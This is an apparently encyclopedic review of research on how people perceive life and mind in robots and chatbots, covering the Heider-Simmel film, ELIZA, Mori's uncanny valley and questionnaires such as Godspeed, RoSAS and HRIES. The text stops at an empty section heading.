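# Perceived animacy and mind in AI systems, and whether seeming alive makes people comfortable or uneasy

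## Seeing life and mind in machines, 1944 to 2006

People often respond to robots, voice assistants and chatbots as if they were alive or had feelings or minds. They thank a voice assistant, wince when someone kicks a walking robot, and tell a chatbot things they have told nobody else. Psychologists, roboticists and software designers study these reactions under several names, including perceived animacy, anthropomorphism and mind perception. Much of the research is about how the impression of life or mind arises, and the rest is about how it affects people, who can find a machine that seems alive pleasant or very unpleasant to be around. The best-known idea in the field is the uncanny valley, which the Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori proposed in 1970. He suggested that people like robots better the more human they look, until the resemblance is almost complete, when liking gives way sharply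 to unease.

This report is about what people perceive and feel, not whether any machine is conscious. People's reactions to a machine can't show whether it is conscious, since viewers in 1944 saw fear and jealousy even in pieces of cardboard.

### Terms

Animacy is how alive something seems to an observer. Human likeness is how closely a machine resembles a person in looks, movement, voice or behaviour. Anthropomorphism is attributing human traits, feelings or intentions to something that is not human. Mind attribution, called mind perception in many papers, is judging or treating something as having mental capacities. Researchers usually divide these capacities into agency (planning, acting and exerting self-control) and experience (feeling such things as pain, fear or pleasure).

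People run the four ideas together in ordinary talk because they go together in human beings, but in other things they separate easily. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* that someone can treat a river or a mountain as alive without crediting it with a human psychology, which is animacy with very little anthropomorphism. A shop mannequin has plenty of human likeness but no animacy, at least until it moves. A driver who complains that the car is sulking on a cold morning anthropomorphises it, but would be baffled if asked whether it is alive. A diner who thinks a lobster suffers in boiling water attributes a mind to an animal that looks and behaves nothing like a person.

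Comfort is ease in a machine's presence, which researchers study through liking, trust and willingness to interact. Eeriness is the unease people describe as creepy or uncanny. It differs from dislike, since a person can dislike a printer without finding it eerie.

### The film of moving shapes

Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel, psychologists at Smith College, thought that earlier studies of how people read each other had relied too much on photographs of faces. For *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior* (1944), they instead made a film of moving shapes, about two and a half minutes long. They cut a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc out of cardboard, laid them on a glass plate and photographed them frame by frame, shifting the pieces slightly between exposures. The only other thing in view was a rectangle, part of which opened and closed like a door.

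In Heider and Simmel's 1944 film, a large triangle goes into a rectangle and shuts the door. A small triangle and a disc arrive, and the large triangle comes out and repeatedly hits the small one while the disc slips inside. The large triangle goes in after the disc and moves towards it, and the disc darts from corner to corner. Then the small triangle opens the door, the disc gets out, and the two close the door on the large triangle. It gets free, follows them twice around the rectangle until they leave the picture, and then breaks the walls by hitting them. Heider and Simmel admitted that a purely geometrical description of these events would be unreadable, which is itself a small piece of evidence that people see the shapes as alive.

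In 1944, Heider and Simmel asked 34 undergraduate women to write down what happened in a short film of moving geometric shapes. One described it almost entirely in geometrical terms, though she called the large triangle "he" near the end. The other 33 described living beings, mostly people and in two cases birds, and 19 of them told a connected story. In a representative one, a man has arranged to meet a girl, but she arrives with another man. The two men fight, the couple escape, and the first man smashes up his own house.

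Another 36 students were told to see the shapes as persons and answer questions about them, and their answers were surprisingly similar. All but one called the large triangle something like aggressive, mean or a bully. Three quarters found the disc timid or dependent, and 61 percent described it as female. Half explained the fight as two men quarrelling over a woman. Asked why the disc went into the house, 92 percent said it was afraid or wanted shelter. When 44 other students saw the film backwards, all but two still saw human actions, but their stories varied widely. In one, the large triangle was a prisoner whom the disc had come to kill, and in another it was a father arguing with his wife over a child.

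The more lasting part of the paper is its analysis of which movements produce which impressions. When one shape reaches another and stops, and the other starts off at that instant in the same direction, viewers see the first hit the second. The order of events determines who hits whom, so the victim becomes the attacker when the film is reversed. Whenever a shape and the door moved together, though, every viewer saw the shape moving the door, whether the film ran forward or backward. Heider and Simmel explained that the door never moved alone while the shapes did so constantly, and that viewers treat whatever moves by itself as a possible source of action. They predicted that if a door moved about on its own and a triangle never did, the door would seem to push the triangle. If one shape travels behind another without touching it, viewers may see chasing or leading, depending on what they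 already believe about the two characters.

Only the first group of students described the film without prompting, so the 1944 study's evidence that people spontaneously see life in moving shapes comes from them alone. They were all women at one college, and the film had a plot. *Attributing Social Meaning to Animated Shapes*, a re-test 75 years later with 32 new films, reports that the 1944 study had been cited more than 3,000 times and that many researchers had kept using its short black-and-white film.

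It is also unclear how literally to take the stories. One student wrote hers as a parody, with a villain, a hero and his "sweet circle", and apologised for not having caught the dialogue. She plainly knew she was looking at shapes. Movement alone can make people describe things in terms of wants and fears, and they do so easily and fairly uniformly. The experiment did not test whether anyone believed these descriptions, and Heider and Simmel did not ask whether viewers enjoyed the impression or found it disturbing.

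### ELIZA

The next demonstration used words instead of movement. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published a program called ELIZA. It searched each sentence a user typed for keywords, split the sentence according to a rule attached to the keyword, and put the pieces into a ready-made reply, changing "my" to "your". If a user mentioned their mother, the program might ask them to say more about their family. If it found no keyword, it gave a stock reply, such as a request to go on, or returned to something the user had typed earlier. Weizenbaum's most famous script imitated a psychotherapist of the kind who mostly reflects a patient's words back. He chose the role because such a therapist can ask almost anything without seeming ignorant, so the program didn't need any knowledge of the world.

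Users became attached to ELIZA in a way that alarmed its maker, Joseph Weizenbaum. His 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason* describes how his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months and surely knew what it was, asked him to leave the room after a few exchanges with it. When he proposed to examine records of people's conversations with the program, they accused him of spying on their intimate thoughts. Some psychiatrists raised the possibility of automated therapy. Weizenbaum spent much of the rest of his career warning against such reactions.

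Researchers now speak of the ELIZA effect, which Freire and colleagues define as reading more understanding, empathy or intelligence into a program than its mechanism justifies. The original evidence for this well-known effect is weak, consisting of anecdotes from one worried observer, with no comparison group and no measure of what users thought. The secretary's request is also ambiguous. She may have felt that the program understood her, but she may equally have wanted privacy from her boss, as a person writing a diary would, without believing that the program understood anything.

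The anecdotes do show that people will confide in a machine even when they know how it works. The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, whose argument Freire and colleagues discuss, hold that the sense of talking to an agent fades quickly with ELIZA, whose tricks soon repeat, but lasts with the large language models behind present-day chatbots. Freire and colleagues reply that accuracy can decline in long conversations with these models too, and that an impression is not correct just because it lasts longer. It could simply be a stronger ELIZA effect.

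### Computers as social actors

Clifford Nass, Byron Reeves and their students at Stanford University replaced the anecdotes with experiments in the 1990s. They took a finding about how people treat each other, replaced one of the people with a computer, and tested whether the finding still held. Nass, Jonathan Steuer and Ellen Tauber reported a first set of these experiments in 1994 in *Computers Are Social Actors*.

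Most people answer more kindly when a colleague asks how her own talk went than when somebody else asks. The politeness experiment found a similar pattern with computers. Participants were tutored by a computer and took a test, after which the computer praised its own teaching. They then rated its performance on the same computer, on a different computer, or on paper, and those who used the same computer gave it higher ratings. In related experiments, computers spoke with male or female voices, and people applied the usual gender stereotypes. They took praise from a male voice more seriously and rated a female voice as more informative about love and relationships.

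The participants were experienced computer users, and they had been polite to the machine. When the researchers asked them afterwards, they denied that they would ever behave this way, and said that a computer is not a person and does not need to be treated politely.

The Stanford group tested whether people who were polite to a computer were being polite to its programmer. It told some participants that they were dealing with a computer and others that they were dealing with the person who had written the program. The two groups responded differently, which suggests that they had not all been thinking of the programmer. Nass and his colleague Youngme Moon later attributed the behaviour to mindlessness. They argued that words, turn-taking and a familiar role such as tutor trigger social habits, which people follow without asking whether they fit.

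This account is plausible, and it requires a choice about what "mind attribution" means, since the term covers both judging that something has a mind and treating it as if it did. The Stanford results show that people can do the second without the first, so a person's manners towards a computer and their sincerely stated beliefs about it are poor evidence of each other. Some researchers now use a separate term, sociomorphing, for social responses to things that people do not anthropomorphise. However, a kinder rating on a questionnaire is a mild form of social treatment, and it does not show that people respond to computers as fully as to one another. The experiments looked for similarities to how people treat one another, so they were unlikely to reveal much about the differences.

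These studies also had little to do with unease, because their computers were beige boxes that sometimes talked, and no one had reason to find them creepy. The idea that resemblance to people might itself be a problem had come earlier, from robotics, but had attracted almost no attention.

### Mori's essay of 1970

In 1970 Mori, then a professor at the Tokyo Institute of Technology, published a short essay called "Bukimi no tani" in *Energy*, a magazine of Esso's Japanese subsidiary. It is usually read today in the authorised English version, Mori (2012), *The Uncanny Valley*. Mori begins by observing that in many relations one quantity always rises with another, as when a driver presses the accelerator harder and the car goes faster, and that people come to assume everything works this way. But a path to a summit can lead down through a valley, and Mori writes that he had noticed such a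 valley on the road to humanlike robots.

The horizontal axis of Mori's graph is human likeness, from none to complete. The vertical axis is *shinwakan*, which the translation renders as "affinity", and it extends below zero. Mori illustrates points along the curve with examples.

An industrial robot has an arm that stretches, contracts and rotates, but no face or legs. People feel almost nothing for it, so it sits near the origin of Mori's graph. A toy robot has a sturdy mechanical body with a face, two arms and two legs, and children grow attached to it, so it stands halfway up the first hill. Covering a bolted metal arm with skin and adding some plumpness raises affinity further. The example that had set Mori thinking was a realistic prosthetic hand. The best ones had wrinkles, veins, fingernails and even fingerprints, and a person could mistake one for a real hand at a glance. But anyone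 who shook it would feel a limp grip, the wrong texture and a cold surface. Mori counts affinity at that moment as negative and puts the hand near the bottom of the dip.

The curve climbs again after the valley, and Mori places the bunraku puppet on this rise. Bunraku is a traditional Japanese theatre in which three puppeteers work a figure about a metre tall. Up close, the puppet is less realistic than the prosthetic hand, but Mori argues that an audience watching from theatre seats ignores its size and becomes absorbed in the movement of its hands and eyes. A healthy living person is at the second peak.

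Mori argues that movement strengthens both people's affinity for machines and their unease. A switched-off industrial robot is just a greasy machine, but people begin to warm to it when its gripper is programmed to move like a hand, at close to human speed. For things already in the valley, movement makes the unease worse. Mori describes a motorised prosthetic hand that detects faint currents in the wearer's arm muscles and moves its fingers accordingly, and he is sure that it would make people uneasy. He also imagines a craftsman who goes down to his workshop at night and sees the mannequins start to move. His last example is a robot built for the 1970 world exposition in Osaka, with 29 pairs of artificial muscles in its face. Its designer found that when the robot smiled at half speed, it looked creepy instead of happy.

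Robertson (2020), in *No Place for Robots*, checked the Japanese original and found that the English graphs differ from Mori's. Mori's first graph marked only the toy robot and the puppet, with nothing in the valley between them. His second drew separate curves for still and moving things.

| Part of the curve | Still | Moving |
|---|---|---|
| First rise | stuffed animal | industrial robot, humanoid robot |
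| Valley | mask of an emaciated man, corpse, prosthetic hand | walking corpse, motorised prosthetic hand, disabled person |
| Second rise | ordinary doll, mask of an old man | bunraku puppet, ill person, healthy person |

The translation leaves out the disabled person. Robertson suspects the omission was meant to be tactful, but thinks it only draws attention to the essay's insensitivity towards disabled people. Robertson reads Mori as taking the reactions of an "average, healthy person" as the standard and blaming the wearer of a lifelike prosthetic hand for upsetting that person.

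Mori advises designers to aim for the first peak, where a robot looks moderately human and people feel a good deal of affinity for it, because the second peak lies across the valley and a small error sends a robot into it. He even recommends deliberately nonhuman design. Eyeglasses look nothing like eyeballs and can still be attractive, and he would rather see a stylish artificial hand than a sad imitation. As a model, he offers a carved wooden hand with no fingerprints and visible grain.

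Mori then guesses at a cause of the eerie feeling. On his graph, a healthy person is at the second peak of the curve for moving things. When that person dies and becomes still, cold and pale, they fall to the bottom of the curve for still things, where corpses are. He supposes that the feeling belongs to an instinct for self-preservation, and a footnote limits this to protection from nearby dangers, such as corpses or members of other species, rather than storms and floods. He says he has not thought about it deeply.

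Karl MacDorman, a robotics researcher who has translated Mori twice, observes in *Chikamatsu, Mori, and the uncanny valley* (2025) that the two frightening stories in Mori's essay are both about animacy. The handshake leaves a person unsure whether something that seemed alive is alive, and the workshop leaves a craftsman unsure whether things that seemed dead are dead. MacDorman connects these doubts with the psychiatrist Ernst Jentsch, who traced uncanny feelings to them in 1906, though Mori reached the same idea independently.

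### What the curve rests on

Mori drew the curve without taking measurements or surveying anyone, and its axes have no fixed intervals. In *An Uncanny Mind*, an interview with Kageki (2012), he called the valley "my intuition" and traced it to a childhood dislike of wax figures and to the electronic hands of the day. He had meant it more as advice for robot designers than as a scientific statement. No robot could pass for a person in 1970, so the right-hand part of the graph was a forecast based on puppets, masks and artificial hands.

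Others have shared Mori's intuition. MacDorman translates an interview with the Japanese playwright Chikamatsu Monzaemon, who died in 1724 and who told of a court lady so in love that she ordered a wooden statue of the man, accurate down to the pores and the number of teeth. She found the statue vacant and eerie, threw it out, and fell out of love with the man as well. The story is an anecdote rather than data, but it makes it seem less likely that Mori's idea was just a personal quirk.

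The horizontal axis is a bigger problem than the missing numbers, because Mori uses "human likeness" in more than one sense. The old man's mask in his table is highly stylised, with closed eyes and evenly spaced wrinkles, and physically it looks no more human than the emaciated man's mask. Yet Mori places it far to the right. MacDorman's explanation is that Mori was ranking what the masks represent, which is an old man in one case and a ghost from hell in the other. In an unpublished 2005 comment, Mori proposed placing the face of a Buddhist statue above and to the right of the healthy person. If the axis mixes physical resemblance with closeness to an ideal, something can be placed further left because it is eerie, which makes the valley partly a matter of definition. Kätsyri, Förger and colleagues (2015) add, in *A review of empirical evidence on different uncanny valley hypotheses*, that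 human likeness is not a single quality and that a designer could vary it in an almost unlimited number of ways. Some of these variations may produce a valley and others may not.

The vertical axis is labelled *shinwakan*, which is not an everyday Japanese word. Translators have rendered it as familiarity, likableness, comfort level and affinity. MacDorman told Live Science, in *Robotics' Uncanny Valley Gets New Translation*, that none of these captures it. He understands it as the feeling of being in the presence of another human being, in synchrony with someone, and its negative as the moment when that feeling breaks down. Robertson translates it more literally as "familiar feeling".

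The choice matters because it determines what an experimenter should ask. Familiarity and liking are different, since people can like a stranger's face and find a well-known film monster eerie. Negative liking also makes sense, but it is hard to say what negative familiarity would be. Two teams could test "Mori's hypothesis" with different questions and get opposite answers without either being wrong.

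The name "uncanny valley" is also a slightly inaccurate translation. *Bukimi* means eerie or ominous, so "valley of eeriness" would be closer. The English phrase comes from a 1978 book on robots by the art critic Jasia Reichardt. It has led many writers to link Mori to Sigmund Freud's essay on the uncanny, though Mori mentions neither Freud nor psychology. MacDorman kept the phrase in 2012 because it was already well known.

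### Android builders take up the idea

Mori told Kageki that the essay had received no response in 1970. Robertson's searches of Google Scholar support this, at least in English. They found 32 entries between 1970 and 1980, 23 in the next decade and 40 in the one after that. The count then rose to about 1,400 between 2000 and 2010, and to over 11,000 in the decade to 2020.

The situation changed because people had started building androids, robots made to pass as closely as possible for real people, with skin, hair and clothes. (A humanoid, by contrast, has a human body plan but is still plainly a machine.) MacDorman was at Hiroshi Ishiguro's laboratory at Osaka University, the centre of this work. Between one and two one morning in 2005, he and a colleague, Takashi Minato, translated Mori's essay into English for MacDorman's own reference. The rough translation circulated for seven years.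 Also in 2005, a robotics conference held a workshop on the uncanny valley, and Mori dates foreign interest in the idea from that workshop.

The Osaka group wanted to use androids to study people. According to Scientific American's *Android Science*, the group found that people who paused to think during a conversation looked away from Ishiguro's android Repliee, as they did from a human partner. Ishiguro's team proposed using broken eye contact to measure how humanlike an android is. The finding resembles the Stanford politeness result, in which people also extended a social habit to a machine without deciding to, although people may look away from all sorts of things when they need to concentrate.

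In the workshop paper *Androids as an Experimental Apparatus*, MacDorman reasoned that small flaws seem eerie only in very humanlike robots, perhaps because only these make an observer apply the detailed expectations that people have of each other. An eerie feeling would then be a sign that a robot was humanlike enough to be judged as a person but had fallen short. He also noted that few researchers had directly investigated Mori's uncanny valley hypothesis in 35 years.

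The experiment in that paper tested Mori's guess about death. MacDorman drew on terror management research, in which reminders of mortality make people warmer towards those who support their view of the world and cooler towards those who threaten it. He recruited 63 volunteers from an online gaming site and showed about half of them a photograph of an android and the others a photograph of a young woman. Everyone then rated two politicians and two foreign students on nine-point scales. Those who had seen the android rated a charismatic politician 0.93 points higher on average than the other group did, and a politician who stressed relationships slightly lower. They also gave a lower rating to a student who criticised their country, 4.03 against 4.88. Reminders of death produce the same pattern. But the android in the photograph was switched off and detached from its body, with sunken eyes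 rolled upwards. It very likely made people think of corpses, so the result is little evidence of how people react to an android in working order.

In 2006, MacDorman and Ishiguro tested Mori's uncanny valley curve itself, using morphing software to make a graded series of images from a mechanical-looking humanoid to a human being. The midpoint was a picture of an android, according to *Does the Uncanny Valley Exist?* (Burleigh, Schoenherr and Lacroix, 2013). Mori had placed his objects on the horizontal axis by eye, and this was the first time the axis consisted of images that an experimenter had put in order beforehand. The blended images were eerier, as the valley would predict.

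This became one of the classic results in the field, but there were reasons to doubt it. According to *The Topography of the Uncanny Valley*, MacDorman and Ishiguro ran no statistical test of whether the relation was a straight line or a curve. Burleigh and colleagues think the findings could be interpreted in other ways. The series also ran only from one robot through one android to one man, and equal steps in the software may not look equal to a viewer. Software that blends a machine's face with a man's can leave ghostly edges and features that fit neither, and viewers may have found the middle pictures eerie because of these flaws. By 2007, other researchers were looking for the dip themselves.

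## Measuring aliveness and mind, from 2007

To test Mori's curve, researchers have to measure how alive a machine seems, or how much of a mind it seems to have. Heider and Simmel had collected stories, and the Stanford group had inferred from polite ratings that people treat computers socially, but neither method gives a robot a score that other laboratories can compare with their own. From 2007, psychologists and roboticists built questionnaires to produce such scores. Some of their wording has shaped the later dispute over whether lifelike machines put people at ease.

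### The mind survey

*Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007) tested whether people rank things along a single line, from no mind to a full one, as most researchers had assumed. Visitors to a website compared thirteen characters. Seven were living human forms: a fetus, a baby, a five-year-old girl, a woman, a man, a man in a persistent vegetative state, and the visitor. The others were a frog, a pet dog, a wild chimpanzee, a dead woman, God, and a sociable robot named Kismet.

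Each visitor chose one mental capacity, such as feeling pain or making plans, and compared all 78 possible pairs of characters, marking on a five-point scale which one had more of it. For example, a visitor might judge whether a five-year-old girl or a chimpanzee is more likely to feel pain. Gray and colleagues analysed 2,399 completed surveys from 2,040 people.

They averaged the answers to give every character a score on each of 18 capacities, then looked for capacities whose scores rose and fell together across characters. If characters with high scores for hunger also have high scores for fear, one underlying dimension may account for both. They used principal components analysis, a statistical method that finds a small number of dimensions that reproduce most of the variation in the scores. Two dimensions reproduced 97 percent of it.

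Gray and colleagues named the two dimensions of mind perception experience and agency. Experience covers eleven capacities, starting with hunger, fear, pain and pleasure, and agency covers seven, starting with self-control, morality and memory. *Supporting Online Material for Dimensions of Mind Perception* (2007) gives the loadings, which show how closely each capacity follows each dimension. Hunger loads 0.97 on experience and 0.15 on agency, while self-control loads 0.18 on experience and 0.97 on agency. Consciousness loads almost equally on both, at 0.71 on experience and 0.69 on agency.

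The adult humans scored high on both agency and experience, the capacity to feel. *Robots with Display Screens* (Broadbent, Kumar and colleagues, 2013) describes the robot, Kismet, as having moderate agency and very little experience. That put it below the adults on both, but above the baby, the chimpanzee and the dog on agency. The dog was roughly the robot's opposite, with less agency and more experience. Overall, the character closest to Kismet was the dead woman.

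These positions are relative because visitors only compared characters with each other, and Gray and colleagues then rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1. The robot's place on the chart therefore shows that people thought it was better than a dog at things like planning and self-control, but not whether they thought it was good at them. The website's description may also have raised Kismet's scores, since it called the robot "his" and stated as fact that Kismet perceives social signals.

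The two dimensions, agency and experience, were linked to different moral judgments. When visitors had to choose which of two characters deserved punishment for causing a death, their choices correlated much more with agency (0.82) than with experience (0.22). When they had to choose which one it would hurt them more to harm, their choices correlated with experience (0.85) more than agency (0.26). Liking rose with both dimensions, but this may not mean that people like machines better the more mind they see in them. Only one of the thirteen characters was a machine, and Gray and Wegner (2012), in *Feeling robots and human zombies*, later proposed that robots unsettle people by seeming able to feel.

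The single line was also a reasonable approximation. Before the dimensions were rotated to make them easier to interpret, the first accounted for 88 percent of the variation and the second for 8 percent. The ratings also came from a particular group. About three quarters of the visitors were white and 70 percent were Christian. Republicans attributed less agency to the robot than Democrats did.

### Three dimensions instead of two

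Weisman, Dweck and Markman (2017), in *Rethinking people's conceptions of mental life*, repeated the 2007 survey and got the same two dimensions, but disputed what they mean. Each participant in 2007 had considered only one capacity, so the method could show how people sort creatures but not whether they think capacities such as joy and pain belong together.

Weisman and colleagues reversed the design, asking each participant about 40 capacities of a single thing. In their first study, 200 people judged a beetle and 205 judged a robot. They chose these two because people disagree about their capacities. Nearly everyone agrees that a human adult can feel hungry and remember things, and answers that do not vary can't show which capacities go together. The answers formed three clusters, which appeared again in three further studies, the last covering 21 things from a person to a stapler. The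 body cluster includes hunger, pain and tiredness. The heart cluster includes embarrassment, pride, guilt and telling right from wrong. The mind cluster includes remembering, seeing, detecting sounds and working toward a goal.

In *How Many Dimensions of Mind Perception Really Are There?*, Malle (2019) objected to the 2007 dimensions on other grounds, arguing that too many capacities belonged to both and that agency combined capacities as different as memory and morality. Across several samples, using lists of up to 60 capacities, Malle also found three dimensions, but with different boundaries from Weisman's. Affect covers bodily needs and emotions. Moral and mental regulation covers values, deliberate choice and understanding other minds. Reality interaction covers perceiving, learning, communicating and acting.

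| Capacity | Gray and colleagues | Weisman and colleagues | Malle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunger | experience | body | affect |
| Joy | experience | heart | affect |
| Telling right from wrong | agency | heart | moral and mental regulation |
| Remembering | agency | mind | reality interaction |

The number of dimensions researchers find depends partly on which capacities they list and on whether people compare creatures or capacities. Malle found that it also depends on what people are thinking about. When participants chose the capacities they would *want* in a household or military robot, negative feelings such as anger and stress separated from positive ones such as gratitude, and moral capacities separated from social understanding, giving five dimensions in total.

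For research on robots, agency is the more problematic of the two 2007 dimensions because it combines reality interaction and moral judgment in a single score. A machine that can see, remember and move about has a good deal of reality interaction but perhaps no moral judgment. Experience has held up better, since it is close to Malle's affect dimension. Most studies of robots still use agency and experience.

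### The Godspeed questionnaire

Roboticists wanted a quicker measure that covered aliveness as well as mind, and many had been making up their own questions. In *Measurement instruments for the anthropomorphism, animacy, likeability, perceived intelligence, and perceived safety*, Bartneck, Croft and Kulic (2009) remarked that an engineer would hardly trust a voltmeter designed by a psychologist without proof that it worked, and that psychologists could feel the same about an engineer's questionnaire. They gathered existing questions into five short questionnaires, one for each concept in the title, and called the set Godspeed because they hoped it would help robot makers on their way.

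Every question is a pair of opposite words with the numbers 1 to 5 between them. The animacy questionnaire has six pairs, which Bartneck and colleagues adapted from four questions in an earlier study. Suppose that a hospital uses a waist-high delivery robot on wheels, with two cartoon eyes on a screen, and that it turns promptly towards anyone who speaks to it. A nurse might score it like this:

| Pair (1 to 5) | Score | The nurse's reason |
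|---|---|---|
| Dead / alive | 2 | obviously a machine, though it has eyes |
| Stagnant / lively | 3 | busy, but slow |
| Mechanical / organic | 1 | metal and wheels |
| Artificial / lifelike | 2 | the eyes blink |
| Inert / interactive | 4 | takes spoken requests |
| Apathetic / responsive | 4 | turns at once when called |

The scores add up to 16, and dividing by six gives an animacy of 2.67, a little under the middle of the scale. The average doesn't show that the nurse doesn't find the robot very alive, and that most of the score above the minimum comes from how it responds to people. A furry toy that seemed to breathe but ignored everybody could also score 2.67, with high marks for being alive, organic and lifelike and the lowest marks for the last two pairs.

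Bartneck and colleagues checked whether the six answers tend to agree, using the standard statistic, Cronbach's alpha. It approaches 1 when people who give a high answer to one question also give high answers to the others, and researchers commonly want at least 0.7. One study had used the new animacy questionnaire, and its alpha was 0.702. The anthropomorphism questionnaire's alphas were higher, between 0.86 and 0.93. Bartneck and colleagues warned that a score such as 2.67 has little meaning by itself, though developers can use the scores to compare two versions of a robot. They also expected answers to change as people got used to robots.

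The Godspeed questionnaire measures comfort as "perceived safety", using only three word pairs (anxious/relaxed, agitated/calm and quiescent/surprised) on which people rate their own state instead of the robot's. Bartneck and colleagues tried the pairs on 16 people watching a robot arm. They were more anxious and more surprised the faster the arm moved. The pairs are a sensible measure of nervousness around heavy machinery, but none of the 24 Godspeed questions is about eeriness, so a researcher who uses only this set could miss the reaction that Mori described.

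### Flaws and replacements

The best-known flaw, which Bartneck and colleagues acknowledged, is that the pair artificial/lifelike appears in both the animacy and the anthropomorphism questionnaires. If the nurse gave the delivery robot a 2 on that pair and her colleague gave it a 5, but they agreed on everything else, the colleague's average would be 0.5 higher for animacy and 0.6 higher for anthropomorphism. Because the shared item moves both scores in the same direction, it is harder to tell whether seeming alive and seeming human have different effects. Bartneck and colleagues thought some overlap natural, since being alive is part of being human, and advised researchers to check the correlation whenever they used both questionnaires.

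Other researchers found problems with the questionnaire set as a whole. In the HRI Scale Database's *Godspeed scale* (2024), expert reviewers scored it 23 percent on a checklist for developing questionnaires. They found no account of how its makers arrived at the questions and no statistical test of whether the questions form five groups. *Preliminary validation of the European Portuguese version of the Robotic Social Attributes Scale* (Oliveira, Arriaga and colleagues, 2021) summarises later checks, which did not reproduce the groups and found that scores on different questionnaires correlated highly. Godspeed still became one of the most widely used instruments in the field, and researchers have since pooled its results from many experiments to look for Mori's dip.

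In 2010, Chin-Chang Ho and Karl MacDorman were among the first to try to replace the Godspeed questionnaire, with a new one designed for research on the uncanny valley. A graph of liking against human likeness can be misleading if the questions for the two axes partly measure the same general approval. They therefore wrote separate sets of questions for humanness, eeriness and attractiveness, and chose them so that eeriness scores would not simply follow humanness scores. Their questionnaire had no separate scale for aliveness.

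In 2017 Carpinella, Wyman, Perez and Stroessner built a new questionnaire, the Robotic Social Attributes Scale (RoSAS), from the Godspeed questions. *Evaluating Social Perception of Human-to-Robot Handovers* describes the faults they wanted to fix, including word pairs that differ in more than one respect. (The opposite of "apathetic" could as easily be "passionate" as "responsive".) They used factor analysis, a close relative of the method behind the mind survey, and found three dimensions, which they called warmth, competence and discomfort. The animacy questions did not form a dimension of their own. "Organic" fell under warmth, while "interactive" and "responsive" fell under competence, so the delivery robot's animacy score of 2.67 had averaged two different impressions.

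RoSAS uses single words instead of pairs. People mark from 1 to 9 how strongly they associate each of 18 words with a robot, and the six for discomfort are scary, strange, awkward, dangerous, awful and aggressive. The HRI Scale Database's *Robotic Social Attribute Scale (RoSAS)* (2024) notes that its makers did not explicitly define discomfort, and the six words describe different qualities. An industrial press, for example, is dangerous without being strange. When Oliveira and colleagues gave a Portuguese translation to 185 young adults, the original grouping fitted the answers poorly. They got a good fit only after cutting the list to 11 words, and "organic" was one of the words they removed.

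The Human–Robot Interaction Evaluation Scale, or HRIES, restores animacy as a scale and measures unease separately. Lebrun, Bartneck and Vonasch (2026), in *The Role of Agent's Anthropomorphism in Shaping Phantom Costs*, list its sixteen words, which people rate from 1 to 7. Four measure animacy (human-like, real, alive, natural) and four measure disturbance (scary, creepy, weird, uncanny). The others cover sociability and what Lebrun and colleagues call intentionality, with words such as rational and self-reliant. HRIES is the most useful of the questionnaires for studying whether seeming alive makes people uneasy, because a robot can score high on animacy and low on disturbance, or the reverse. However, the animacy words include "human-like", so a very lifelike robot cat would score lower for not resembling a person.

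For *It almost wanted to hurt someone*, Turner, Vanderschantz and colleagues (2026) built a robot with a face, shape and movements meant to be creepy. Its disturbance score was only moderate and varied a good deal between people, whose descriptions ranged from "angry and unfriendly" to "cool and cute". Turner and colleagues suspect this is partly because the scale is too blunt and partly because creepiness depends heavily on the observer.

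### Eyes, faces and a suspicious offer

Dolan (2026), in *The presence of robot eyes affects perception of mind*, reports two experiments by Jari Hietanen, Samuli Linnunsalo and Dennis Küster. They generated 48 realistic pictures of humanoid robots, in pairs that differed only in whether the robot had eyes, and asked 200 people to rate the robots' capacities, such as acting with self-control and feeling fear, from 1 to 9. Robots with eyes got higher ratings for both agency and experience. The difference was larger for childlike robots. Robots with a screen for a face scored slightly higher than those with a solid face.

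Such ratings are an explicit measure, since participants know what they are judging. Hietanen and colleagues added an implicit measure, in which researchers infer a judgment from something participants aren't trying to report. They gave 100 other people the implicit association test, a timed task in which participants sort pictures and words with the same few keys. People tend to be faster when a picture and a word that share a key already go together in their mind. Participants were faster when robots with eyes shared a key with words like "autonomous" or "emotional" than when they shared one with words like "mindless" or "unfeeling".

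The two measures agreed, which makes it less likely that participants gave the ratings they thought the researchers wanted. But people can associate two things quickly without believing they go together. Most people would pair a skull with "evil" faster than with "kind", for example, without believing that the skull is evil. The pictures were also still, and Hietanen and colleagues made the eyeless versions by erasing the eyes, so some of the gap may come from faces that looked as if something was missing.

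In an earlier, similar study by Broadbent and colleagues, a real wheeled robot with a screen took thirty people's blood pressure three times. The screen showed a humanlike face, the same face in silver with blank holes for eyes, or the words "healthcare robot". People rated how alive the robot seemed from 0 to 100, and the average was 20 with no face, 31 with the silver face and 41 with the humanlike one. They also rated its agency and experience higher with either face than with none. Eighteen people liked the humanlike version best, nine preferred no face, and three chose the silver one.

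The humanlike face made the robot seem more alive, and people preferred it, but its aliveness rating of 41 out of 100 was still on the machine's side of the scale. The silver face was the eeriest, at 54 against 40 for the humanlike face, although it seemed less alive. Within each version, people who found the robot more alive did not find it noticeably eerier, but with only thirty participants, the study could easily have missed a modest link. Everyone also saw all three versions and knew that the aim was to find out which robot people liked best, which probably encouraged them to contrast the versions.

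Lebrun and colleagues used the HRIES on a wider range of bodies in an experiment about what they call phantom costs, the hidden catches that people imagine when an offer seems too generous. The 664 participants read about a robot or a man in the street who points out a free parking space and, in half of the stories, also offers $10 to park there. A picture showed either Ishiguro or one of five robots. The robots ranged from Jibo, a small device with a round head, through the humanoids Nao and Romeo, to Geminoid, an android copy of Ishiguro.

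Ishiguro had the highest animacy score, and his android came a distant second. The other four robots did not differ reliably from each other, although their human likeness scores in an existing database of robot pictures range from 1 to 62 out of 100. Disturbance was low for the plainer robots and much higher for the android, as Mori would have expected. But Ishiguro was as disturbing as his android, apparently because people do not like a strange man waving them into a parking space. The $10 raised disturbance across all six from 3.08 to 3.76 and left animacy unchanged.

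Lebrun and colleagues observe that the total HRIES score, which combines all sixteen words, resembles an uncanny valley, with the android at the bottom. The total counts disturbance in reverse, but the human original was rated as disturbing as his android and scored higher because he seemed more alive. Someone who read only the total would wrongly conclude that comfort dips just short of full human likeness and then recovers. The participants also filled in the questionnaire after reading the story, so their scores describe a robot making a dubious offer, not the robot by itself. Imagined catches increased mainly with disturbance and very slightly with animacy.

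### Denials and behaviour

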